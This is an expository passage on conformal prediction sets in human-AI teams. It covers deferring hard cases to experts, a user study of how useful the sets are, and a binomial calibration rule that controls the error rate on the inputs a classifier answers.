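A valid set of 200 labels is of little use to a person, so the system could instead hand the case to an expert without a set. In *On the Utility of Prediction Sets in Human-AI Teams*, Babbar, Bhatt and Weller (2022) developed a method that defers some inputs to an expert and builds conformal sets for the rest. They proved that deferral can reduce the size of the remaining sets. In experiments with 120 participants, people rated these sets as more useful than ordinary conformal sets. The evidence is weak because, as Cresswell, Sui and colleagues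 point out, the experimenters hand-picked images to highlight cases where their method produced smaller sets.

In the larger trial, conformal sets helped people most when they contained a single label, so a system that abstains instead of showing large sets probably loses little. But people working without help were also less accurate on the inputs with large sets. The cases on which a system abstains therefore tend to be hard for people too, and need more time or a better-qualified person.

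Abstaining does not weaken the overall guarantee if we count each abstention as the set of all labels, which always contains the true label. But the error rate on the inputs that are answered can exceed ε.

A user can control that error by fixing the rule for abstaining before calibration, for example by answering only when the classifier's top score is above 0.5. The calibration examples that pass this test are independent draws from the distribution of answered inputs, so the binomial rule applies to them. If 6,000 of 10,000 examples pass, the binomial rule allows 561 misses, or 9.4%, at ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. That is only slightly stricter than the 9.5% allowed with the full calibration set, and the guarantee now covers the cases in which someone will act on the set. The rule for abstaining can't be a limit on the size of the final sets, because their size depends on the threshold set during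 calibration.
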